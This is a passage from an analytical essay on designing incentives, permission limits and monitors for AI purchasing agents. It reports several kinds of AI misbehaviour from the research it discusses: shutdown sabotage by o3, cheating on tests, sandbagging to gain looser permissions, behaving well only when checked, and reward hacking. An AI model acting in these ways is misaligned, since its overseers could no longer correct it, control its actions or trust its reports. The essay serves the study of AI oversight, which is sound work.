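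Suppose the shop's agent has a budget for a year of cup orders, and the owner takes F dollars out of it after each late delivery. An agent that cares only about making the budget last, and believes that Cedar is late one time in ten, should expect an order from Cedar to cost

360 + 0.1 × F dollars.

Birch costs 440 dollars, so the agent should switch once the fine exceeds 800 dollars. The owner can calculate this without knowing what a point is worth to the agent, because a dollar lost to a fine reduces the budget as much as a dollar spent on cups. But she has to assume the agent takes later orders into account. If it treats every order as a separate task, the fine doesn't hinder anything it is trying to do.

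Arbel and colleagues support their claim mainly by pointing to what agents can already do, such as planning live events and completing long software projects. They also invite sceptical readers to try an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives. The article reports no figures from the simulation, so it doesn't show how often the models changed their behaviour or under which wordings.

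Their examples of adaptation are also easier than the legal case. If a piece of software is missing, the agent's attempt fails at once and an error message appears in its context. A lawsuit may come months later or not at all, so the agent has to look ahead and weigh how likely one is.

The experiments by Singh and colleagues on DeepSeek v4 Pro provide more specific evidence. In one run, a message that the broken test was working again was enough to stop the cheating, even though it changed only the likely consequences of cheating and not the task. But the message made little difference in a similar run, and the consequence of cheating was almost immediate, unlike a fine.

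### Offers and threats to the model

A model that collects points when a task calls for it may only be following instructions. If the prompt asked it to lose as many points as possible, it might do that just as well, which would show that the points mattered only because of the instruction. The fact that o3-mini played for points is therefore weak evidence that a promise of money would change its behaviour in a task that didn't call for earning any. GPT-4o's failure to follow the payoffs is equally weak evidence that it would ignore such a promise.

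In one check, Lu and colleagues raised the hypothetical value of a point from 50 cents to 50 dollars and then to 5,000 dollars, and GPT-4o's results didn't change. This doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent to money. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the best choice, so even a player who cared only about money might not have changed its play. GPT-4o also had no prospect of receiving any of the money.

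The evidence about threats is more direct. Arbel and colleagues describe 2025 experiments in which Palisade Research tested whether models would prevent their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down, though the other models tested didn't show this effect. Models that had already resisted did so more when the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that it would never run again.

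Shutting a model down also stops its work, so these models may have been protecting the task. Arbel and colleagues explain shutdown avoidance this way, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The warning about the only copy is more informative, because shutdown stops the model's work whether or not the warning is given. Arbel and colleagues think the result suggests that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But a model might resist more because no other copy could finish the task, or because the warning prompted it to play the part of a machine that fears death.

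In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models that avoid shutdown pose safety risks. This commitment could serve as an offer to the models, but Arbel and colleagues point out that such a promise can persuade a model to accept shutdown only if what the company preserves shares the model's goals.

An offer of money is also hard to interpret because it reveals what the person making it wants. If the shop's owner promises to donate 50 dollars to a charity when the agent orders from Birch, the agent learns that she wants it to order from Birch, and an obedient agent would switch even if it didn't care about the charity. She could remove the hint by tossing a coin to decide which supplier the donation depends on, and telling the agent that the choice was random. If the agent's orders followed the coin over many tosses, the donation itself would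 be influencing them. A bigger donation should also outweigh a bigger difference in price. If the agent only worked more carefully after reading about money, the wording could be the cause.

### A reward that arrives after the conversation

Suppose that on Monday the owner offers to add 100 dollars to next month's purchasing budget if the agent orders from Birch. She would add the money on Friday, but the conversation ends on Monday. The agent values the order from Cedar at 40 dollars more than the one from Birch, so a person in its place who trusted her would accept.

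Let t be the probability that the agent gives to her keeping the promise, and let s be how much it values a dollar in the hands of whatever does the shop's buying next month, compared with a dollar it can use now. The offer should work if

t × s × 100 > 40.

If t is 0.8, s must be above 0.5. If s is 0, no promise of this kind will work, however large. The value of s depends partly on what the agent is.

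If the agent is the model's weights, it still exists on Friday. But Cedar may use the same model to answer its customers. A single agent would then be trying to lower the price in one conversation and raise it in another, so an incentive that helped it as a buyer would hurt it as a seller. The weights therefore seem a poor choice of agent in a purchase, even though they are easy to identify.

A persona could also return on Friday, since the default assistant appears in many conversations. But a different system prompt might produce a character with other preferences, who would spend the money on things Monday's character didn't want.

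If the agent exists only for the length of a conversation, as Chalmers's view of quasi-desires suggests, the one that was promised the money no longer exists when the owner pays. A model that starts every conversation afresh can only take the owner's word that she will pay. If the agent has memory and tools, software can save a note of the promise, check on Friday whether the money has arrived, and show the model the result in its next session. The agent can then learn from experience whether the owner keeps her word, much as the mouse learned where the cheese was.

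An agent that won't exist on Friday may still care about what happens then, as people do when they make wills. Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone whose goal is to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. In the shop example, s is close to 1 if Monday's agent wants the shop to have cheap cups no matter who buys them, even if the conversation is about to end, and close to 0 if it wants to be the one who buys them. Either kind of agent would have placed the same orders so far. The owner could avoid the question by promising a donation to a cause the agent favours, but t would still matter, and so would how much the agent cares about the cause.

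The question of what the agent is can have more than one right answer. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward from each action, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed description of this system contains two agents, a critic that aims to predict accurately and an actor that aims for a high score from the critic. A coarser description leaves out the critic and contains a single agent that pursues reward. A safety analyst who uses the detailed description but treats only the critic as an agent may conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world, even though the two components together are trying to do so.

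### Counting agents for liability

When an AI agent causes harm, somebody has to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from several companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point without permission. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can say which model decided to use the access point.

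Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to a human who may be responsible for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that acted. They think the law will need both, because owners often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do. Some legal scholars disagree, including Jack Balkin, whom they quote. He holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans when AI systems cause harm.

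Their argument for thick identity uses two imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. Now suppose both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does and hand over her assets, so the law can deter them only by treating them as one agent and punishing both.

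Kenton and colleagues reach a different conclusion about a similar case. Their method for finding agents treats a human and a robot with a shared goal as one agent, which they consider an error and hope to correct. The two conclusions suit different purposes. A penalty that frustrates a shared goal gives both parties a reason to avoid the penalty, but only if both know about it. In Kenton and colleagues' example, the human knows her preferences and the robot has to infer them from her actions. A designer who treated the pair as a single agent might tell one of them about a penalty and wrongly expect the other to adapt.

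AI systems are much harder to separate into individuals than twins are. They can work in swarms, combine models from different companies, replace their parts one at a time, exist for only a few seconds, and copy themselves with or without their memories. Observers must also infer the systems' goals from their behaviour.

Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding these difficulties with a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to 100 dollars. Every authorised action would carry a signature that a supplier or bank could check against a public register. Whatever an AI system did with those permissions would legally be the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp couldn't blame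 a rogue subagent.

They expect A-corps to become coherent agents through incentives and selection. Agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so a manager has reason to share control only with systems that share its goals. Suppose one copy of a model has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other copy research airport taxis but not buy tickets. An A-corp that shares control carelessly will waste its money and fail, while better-organised ones stay in business.

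An A-corp would solve part of the problem with Friday's reward. The owner could pay the 100 dollars into the A-corp's account, where it would stay after the conversation ended, and later sessions could verify that she had paid. But having an account doesn't make Monday's session care about what later sessions can buy. Arbel and colleagues expect selection to favour systems that do care about their A-corp. They also suggest training systems as A-corps from the start, in which case much of the adaptation would happen during training.

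They answer the objection that they attribute human feelings to machines by saying they use words like "want" in a purely behavioural sense. A penalty can work without frightening an agent if the agent reliably acts to protect its resources. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks incentives require feelings, but it doesn't address the doubt that current models behave consistently enough for incentives to work. An AI manager whose preferences change with the wording of its prompt can't easily find other systems that share its goals, and selection removes careless A-corps only if their owners don't keep adding money to their accounts.

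The law also has less leverage over short tasks, because its leverage depends on the agent's continuing need for resources. The shop's agent needs its budget only until it has ordered the cups. If placing that order was its only goal, a judgment against its A-corp the following year takes away nothing it still needs. Arbel and colleagues' argument is strongest for agents that run a warehouse or a business for years.

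Limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour by default, weakens the penalty further. Suppose an A-corp has 500 dollars and can save 200 by taking a shortcut that carries a 10% chance of a 50,000-dollar judgment. The expected damages are 5,000 dollars, but the A-corp can lose at most the 700 dollars it would then have, so its expected loss is only 70 dollars, less than the 200 it saves. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can hold owners personally liable if a company has too little capital, and that trading partners may refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp. Accident victims have no such choice, which is one reason Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require registration.

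Two of the objections they consider are about A-corps that succeed. The first is that a misaligned agent might behave well only until it had enough money and power to stop. They reply that courts can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that agents with a lawful way to acquire resources have less reason to go rogue. But confiscation works only while the courts are stronger than the agent. The second objection is that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. They answer that the gains from automation will go somewhere anyway, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

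They also acknowledge a problem with ownership. If an A-corp's AI managers have goals that its human owner doesn't share, she can take its assets and close it. They think the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let the managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But the coffee shop's owner could deposit her $100 on Friday and withdraw it on Saturday, and an agent that foresaw this would have little reason to order from Birch on Monday.

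## What each reading allows an incentive designer to assume

An agent that expects the owner to withdraw its 100 dollars has little reason to order from Birch. Bergemann and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming the designer can commit. She chooses a mechanism, a rule that maps the agent's reports and actions to rewards and permissions, and can't change it afterwards. Her remaining difficulty is that she doesn't know what kind of agent she is dealing with.

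### An agent of unknown type

In the theory, an agent's type consists of the actions it can carry out, its utility function, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the information it will receive before it acts. For the coffee shop's agent, these are the orders it can place, what it wants from an order, how likely it thinks a late delivery is, and what it will learn from the quotes. The agent knows its type, but the designer knows only how probable each type is.

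The agent first reports a type, truthfully or not. The designer's rule maps this report to a schedule of rewards and a recommended plan, such as "order from Cedar unless it quotes more than nine days". The agent then receives its private information and takes any action it is capable of. Its payoff is its own utility from the result plus the designer's reward. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition, so the same formula covers payments and permissions.

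A mechanism is incentive compatible if the agent does best by reporting honestly and then following the recommendation. The designer has to check the two together, because an agent might gain by both lying and disobeying even if it would gain nothing from doing only one. For example, an agent might fail a test of its bargaining skills on purpose so that the owner lets it order without her approval, and then use those skills to commit the shop to a large contract. Economists call the two problems adverse selection, where the agent hides information about itself, and moral hazard, where it hides what it does. Rauba and colleagues expect both with language models, because whoever delegates a task usually can't see everything the agent has read or how it reached its decision.

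Bergemann and colleagues count test scores, requests for approval and behaviour during a trial period as reports, along with statements, so an agent that deliberately fails a test has misreported its type. On a hard test, an agent can only understate its ability, because an incapable agent can't pass.

Their revelation principle states that any outcome the designer could achieve with some mechanism, she could also achieve by asking the agent for its type and recommending actions it is willing to take. In the original mechanism, each type of agent has a best strategy. The designer can instead ask the agent for its type and carry out the reported type's strategy on its behalf. If the agent could gain by lying about its type, it could also have gained by imitating the other type in the original mechanism, so its strategy there wouldn't have been its best.

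The principle lets the designer consider only the simple kind of mechanism. It doesn't imply that real agents are honest, and honesty may be only one of several stable ways to behave under the mechanism she picks.

### Ordering the right number of cups

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with a state that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The human wants the action to equal the state, and the AI wants it somewhat higher. In the coffee shop, the state could be the number of cups needed next week, in thousands. The agent can work it out from the bookings, but the owner can't. Suppose the agent wants to order 250 more cups than the shop needs, perhaps because graders in training disliked shortages more than leftovers. If θ is the need and a is the order, then

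owner's loss = (a − θ)²,
agent's utility = −(a − θ − 0.25)².

If the owner leaves the agent alone, it orders θ + 0.25, and her loss is 0.25² = 0.0625. If she takes over and orders 500 cups every week, her expected loss is the average of (θ − 0.5)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. She does better with the biased agent because it knows how many cups are needed. Without any other control, the agent is worth using as long as it over-orders by less than about 289 cups (√(1/12) ≈ 0.289 thousand). *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds can be rational with moderate misalignment if the AI is sufficiently better informed or can do more.

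The owner could also cap orders at 750 cups. When the shop needs fewer than 500, the agent still orders 250 too many, and the loss is 0.0625. When the shop needs more, the agent orders 750, which is anywhere from 250 too many to 250 too few, and the loss averages about 0.021. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected loss is about 0.042.

Finally, she could charge the agent 0.5 for every thousand cups, in the units of its utility. The agent then maximises

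−(a − θ − 0.25)² − 0.5a.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = θ, so the loss is 0. The agent still wants 250 extra cups, but the charge exactly offsets this. The owner only has to know how biased the agent is, not how many cups the shop needs.

### What the reward is

The last calculation depends on the agent adding the owner's charge to its own utility at full value. Let k be the weight that the agent actually gives to the charge. This weight isn't part of the original example, and neither are the figures that follow from it. The agent now orders

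θ + 0.25 × (1 − k).

If the agent gives the charge half weight (k = 0.5), it orders 125 cups too many, and the loss is about 0.016. If it gives the charge no weight (k = 0), the loss is 0.0625, the same as with no charge. If it gives the charge double weight (k = 2), it orders 250 cups too few. An agent that minimised the utility an observer had attributed to it, like the reversed agent that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows, would have a k of −1 and order 500 cups too many.

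On the literal reading, if preferences are what training has reinforced, the reward would most naturally be the training reward, but the finished agent doesn't add that reward to anything. If the charge were the only training reward, every update would favour smaller orders, and nothing would stop the process at θ.

However, developers often also penalise a model during training for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and this penalty can play the part of the agent's own utility. Suppose the model's orders initially follow a bell curve around θ + 0.25 with variance s², and the developer subtracts β times a standard measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the expected reward. At the optimum, the trained model orders

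θ + 0.25 − 0.5 × s²/β

on average, which equals θ if β is 2s². The formula for utility plus reward therefore fits this kind of training quite well, and the developer chooses the weight through β. After training, the agent should keep ordering about the right number in similar weeks without any charge. None of this tells the owner what it will do if she announces a new charge.

If preferences are internal states, k measures how much weight the charge has relative to extra cups inside the model. Researchers could look for evidence of this in the activations. For example, they could check whether the score Gemma's preference vector gives a large order falls when the prompt mentions the charge, and falls further when the charge is higher. They would still have to check that the score influences the order, since the corresponding vector in Qwen predicted choices without clearly controlling them.

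On the revealed-preference reading, k is a number the owner can estimate from orders. She could announce a small charge of 0.2 per thousand cups, which should cut each order by 100 × k cups. If orders fall by 50 cups, k is 0.5, and she can remove the whole bias by charging 1 instead of 0.5. She can therefore easily correct for a weak response once she has measured it.

But the estimate is wrong if mentioning a charge changes what the agent wants. An agent might take any charge as a hint that money is tight and order only what the shop needs, and so cut its order by 250 cups whether the charge is 0.2 or 0.4. The owner can test for this by announcing each charge in a separate trial, because an agent that adds the charge to a fixed utility should cut its order twice as much when the charge doubles. Because fitted preferences often shift with the wording, she should keep the rest of the prompt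 the same and treat her estimate as valid only for that prompt.

Under the normative reading, she can predict further from fewer trials. A coherent agent with this utility function has one exchange rate between points and cups, so she can measure k with small charges and calculate the effect of large ones. But a coherent agent could also have a k of zero. Market selection might favour agents that value money, because they need it for later tasks, but that doesn't imply they will value points.

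### Caps, charges and very large rewards

In the theory, a cap at 750 cups is a reward of minus infinity for any larger order. In practice, an agent that ignores points may still place a larger order if the owner only states that penalty in the prompt, but it can't if the payment system rejects such orders. Rauba and colleagues make this distinction by dividing a mechanism into a decision rule, which restricts what can happen, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments and penalties. An enforced cap belongs to the decision rule, and its expected loss is 0.042 for every value of k.

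If the owner thinks the agent gives the charge either full weight or none, the charge beats the cap when she puts the chance of full weight above one third. She could also use both. An agent that gave the charge full weight would then order correctly unless the shop needed more than 750 cups, and the expected loss would be about 0.005. If the agent gave the charge no weight, the loss would be 0.042. The charge alone beats using both only if she is more than 80% sure that the agent gives it full weight. An owner who hasn't tested her agent should probably keep the cap.

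The more ambitious mechanisms depend even more on k. Bergemann and colleagues show that, with two or more agents, a designer can implement any rule the agents are able to carry out, provided agents of different types have different beliefs about one another. She rewards each agent's report according to how well it predicts the others' reports, cancels out the agent's own utility from the actions she wants, and prohibits all other actions. She must know what each type believes, and the rewards must be large enough to outweigh any gain from lying.

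They present the result as a benchmark and point out that rewards for AI agents can be free and unlimited. The coffee shop's owner can write a billion points into a prompt for free, but if the agent gives points no weight, a billion have no more effect than one.

### Asking the agent about itself

The owner may not know the size of the bias either. Suppose the agent over-orders by 100 or 400 cups with equal probability. A charge set for the average of 250 leaves an error of 150 cups in one direction or the other, and a loss of 0.0225, assuming full weight. A cap also has to suit both possibilities. If she knew the bias b, the best cap would be 1 − b, or 900 cups for the mildly biased agent and 600 for the strongly biased one. According to Bergemann and colleagues, the best common cap is

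1 − √(average of b²) ≈ 0.708,

which gives a loss of about 0.047.

If the designer asks the agent how biased it is, a strongly biased agent has a reason to claim a mild bias and get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if agents can claim any bias, and no bias is too large, no menu of permissions does better than the best common cap.

Charges don't solve the problem in this example. Suppose she offers a choice between a light charge of 0.2 per thousand cups, which would correct the mild bias, and a heavy charge of 0.8, which would correct the strong one and comes with a bonus. If negative orders count as returns, the strongly biased agent loses 0.56 on average under the heavy charge, 0.40 in charges and 0.16 from having fewer cups than it wants. It loses only 0.17 under the light charge, so it needs a bonus of at least 0.39 to be honest. But the mildly biased agent loses 0.32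 under the heavy charge and 0.11 under the light one, so it will claim a strong bias for any bonus above 0.21. No bonus keeps both agents honest, because the agent that most needs the heavy charge also orders the most cups and loses the most from the charge.

Tests of ability can work better than questions about bias because agents can't fake a pass. Suppose a weak agent can arrange orders of up to 800 cups and over-orders by 100, while a strong one can arrange up to 1,000 and over-orders by 400. The owner wants to cap the strong agent at 600 and let the weak one order up to its maximum of 800. The strong agent can get the looser limit by deliberately failing the test, which researchers call sandbagging. If the strong agent were instead the less biased one, the owner would give it the looser cap, and it would have no reason to fail. The weak agent would also want that cap but couldn't pass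 the test, so the owner would do as well as if she had known each agent's ability and bias from the start.

An agent might sandbag because it foresees how the owner will use its score, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that selection could produce the same pattern without foresight. If developers retrain or withdraw the models they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking. So even if preferences are read as reinforced dispositions, a designer could get misleading test results from a model that has no plan to mislead her.

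### Instruments and readings

Each instrument requires different assumptions depending on what the designer means by a preference. Each cell in the table gives a condition the instrument needs to work as intended, then a way it can fail.

| Instrument | Literal reading | Revealed-preference reading | Normative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Training must strengthen the intended disposition or desire. It may strengthen another that earned the same reward. | Choices after training must again fit a simple utility function. A function fitted before training may no longer apply. | Training must make choices coherent around the right goal. It may make them coherent around a wrong one. |
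| Permission limit | The software must enforce the limit, and the designer must know which way training biased the agent. A limit set for the wrong bias blocks good actions or allows bad ones. | The software must enforce the limit, and past choices must show where it is needed. Under a new prompt, the agent may err in another direction. | The software must enforce the limit, and the agent's best remaining option must be acceptable. The agent may reach the same end by a permitted route. |
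| Deployment incentive | Training must have made choices depend on such consequences, or an internal state must give them value. The agent may ignore them or treat them as a hint. | The agent must have responded to similar incentives under similar prompts. The announcement may change the preferences it relies on. | The incentive must enter the agent's utility function, and the agent must believe the offer. A coherent agent may place no value on it. |
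| Self-report | The states or habits that guide choices must also shape the report. Training may have taught the model to report what graders like. | Earlier reports must have matched choices. The match may not hold for new questions. | Honesty must be the agent's best strategy. A lie may earn it a looser permission. |

Of the four instruments, only the permission limit can work without the agent's cooperation. The others can do more when they work, as the charge on cups did, so relying on them requires stronger evidence.

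### Gaps in the reward

The charge on cups was a simple reward because the owner knew the bias. If she could learn how many cups the shop had really needed, she could instead penalise the agent by 9 × (a − θ)². An agent with bias b would then order

θ + b / (1 + 9k).

At full weight, the biases of 100 and 400 cups shrink to 10 and 40, and at half weight to about 18 and 73. She no longer needs to know the bias, and a rough idea of k is enough as long as k is positive.

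But her records of leftover cups are more reliable than her records of customers who went elsewhere because the shop had run out. A penalty that counted only leftovers would still restrain an agent that wants too many cups, but it wouldn't correct one that wants too few, so she would need to know which way the agent is biased. Bergemann and colleagues allow for such gaps in their theory, where a reward can depend only on what the designer can measure about the action and the state.

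*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares faulty rewards to incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and real contracts almost never do. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Similarly, OpenAI rewarded an agent for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race.

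Rewards are misspecified for reasons similar to those that leave contracts incomplete. People who write contracts fail to foresee some events, decide that others aren't worth the cost of drafting, and leave out terms that a court couldn't verify. Reward designers also overlook situations, save effort, and have to leave out goals that nobody knows how to train. Sometimes both leave gaps on purpose because they expect better information later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

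Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a limit to the analogy. An employee comes to the job with her own preferences, and her employer has to pay her to put them aside. A designer chooses an AI system's goal, so in principle their goals shouldn't conflict. They answer that a conflict appears as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want. They call a system weakly strategic if it simply does well on its own reward while leaving people worse off, and strongly strategic if it might also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

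This answer treats the stated reward as the system's goal, but the two can differ, as when an agent rewarded for collecting coins learned to run right instead. The designer therefore has to worry about the gap between what she wants and what she rewards, and the gap between what she rewards and what the model learns. Better contracts help with the first gap but may not affect the second.

People fill the gaps in their contracts with law and custom. A buyer doesn't have to specify that the peas must not be rotten, because any court would assume it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to fill gaps in a similar way, so that an agent told to cut costs wouldn't buy cups that leak. An agent would need to know the relevant customs and be disposed to follow them, and having coherent preferences doesn't guarantee either.

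A designer can also leave part of the reward to a third party, as contracts leave disputes to a judge. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, a weaker AI monitor learns how biased the acting agent is and sets its reward. If the monitor is biased toward ordering 100 cups too many, it sets the charge so that the agent orders θ + 0.1, and the human's loss is 0.01. They also design a menu of rewards that would lead the agent to place absurdly large or small orders if the monitor misstated the agent's bias. This removes the monitor's influence, but only if the monitor has a strong enough preference for avoiding such orders and the agent responds to the reward as the theory assumes.

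Small errors may also add up when many businesses use the same model. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI purchasing mistakes needn't distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the buyers share a tendency to over-order, their mistakes are neither independent nor zero on average. Partly for this reason, they resist concluding that economists can simply relabel the people in their existing theories as AI agents.

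### Delegating under unknown alignment

A designer can also limit the damage by controlling what an AI system can influence, without offering it any reward. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who takes medical advice from an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. She knows from past data that a treatment would help 40% of patients. Each correct treatment is worth 1, each unneeded treatment is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

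Suppose she gives the AI a new attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. She will treat everyone in a group if the AI reports that at least half of them need it. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the payoff is 0.4.

In the worst case, the facts are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with her data and she can't detect the lie. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and her payoff is −0.6.

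She can reduce the risk by choosing an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of patients. To get the remaining patients treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, which contradicts her data. She therefore treats at most the small group, and her payoff is about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

Let α be the weight she puts on the worst case, which she can interpret as the probability that the AI is misaligned. The larger attribute gives her 0.4 − α, the smaller one gives 0.2 − 0.4α, and ignoring the AI gives 0. She should choose the larger attribute if α is below one third, choose the smaller one if α is between one third and one half, and ignore the AI if α is above one half.

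Like the enforced cap on orders, the lower limit of −0.2 holds whether or not the AI has stable preferences. Fudenberg and Liang derive it by considering every report that agrees with the designer's data, so it covers a model that lies, one that changes its answer with the wording, and one that guesses. But if the share of patients who need treatment has changed since the designer collected her data, the AI could do more harm than she calculated.

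The readings of preferences matter more for choosing α. Whether the designer treats preferences as learned dispositions or as a summary of choices, a good record in similar cases is evidence about the next one. That evidence is weaker if the AI can tell when someone is checking. Coherence doesn't help much, because an AI that consistently gave the worst possible advice would also be coherent.

### Welfare and responsibility

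None of these calculations depends on whether losing points is bad for the agent. Wang and colleagues say one reason to study AI preferences is that they may be a basis for claims about AI welfare. They tested 20 models from ten providers, and all had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. They suggest that many AI preferences are hard to explain by training objectives.

These results could make it more plausible that models have something like preferences of their own, but an argument about welfare needs another premise. On the revealed-preference reading, that premise would have to be that getting what a system tends to choose is good for it. Most people accept something like this about human beings, whose lives they already believe can go well or badly, but few would accept it about a chess program that reliably chooses one kind of attack.

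The literal reading comes closer to supporting claims about a model's welfare only if it attributes desires to the model and not just reinforced habits. Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Someone who applied this view to language models would still have to argue that the models' internal states are desires of the relevant kind, and perhaps that the models are conscious.

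Whether an agent's preferences are coherent doesn't settle whether it has welfare. People often violate the axioms of expected utility and can still be harmed. If an owner finds that no utility function fits the orders her agent places, she has learned that those orders are hard to predict, but she may have learned nothing about whether the agent can suffer.

Responsibility also needs a separate argument. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, warns that a law which describes an AI system as making a decision can hide the human choices behind the output, including the choice of training data, objectives, thresholds and uses. It recommends that laws reserve the word "decide" for people and institutions, and name the developer, deployer or operator who has each duty.

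Brookings also asserts that AI systems have no intent or understanding, which a supporter of the literal reading might dispute. The recommendation doesn't depend on this claim, because the law can hold an employer liable for what an employee does at work even though the employee has intentions. Arbel and colleagues would let the law treat some AI-run businesses as legal persons, but they base their case on assets that courts can seize and registers that identify who acted, as well as on the agents' goals.

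In the coffee shop, the agent over-orders because it wants 250 extra cups. The developer trained the agent, and the owner decided whether to cap its orders. If the owner is left with boxes of unused cups, deducting points from the agent wouldn't compensate anyone, and she and the developer may disagree about who should pay. To settle this, a court would need to know what the developer had told her about the bias, whether the software let her set a cap, and what their contract said about faulty orders.
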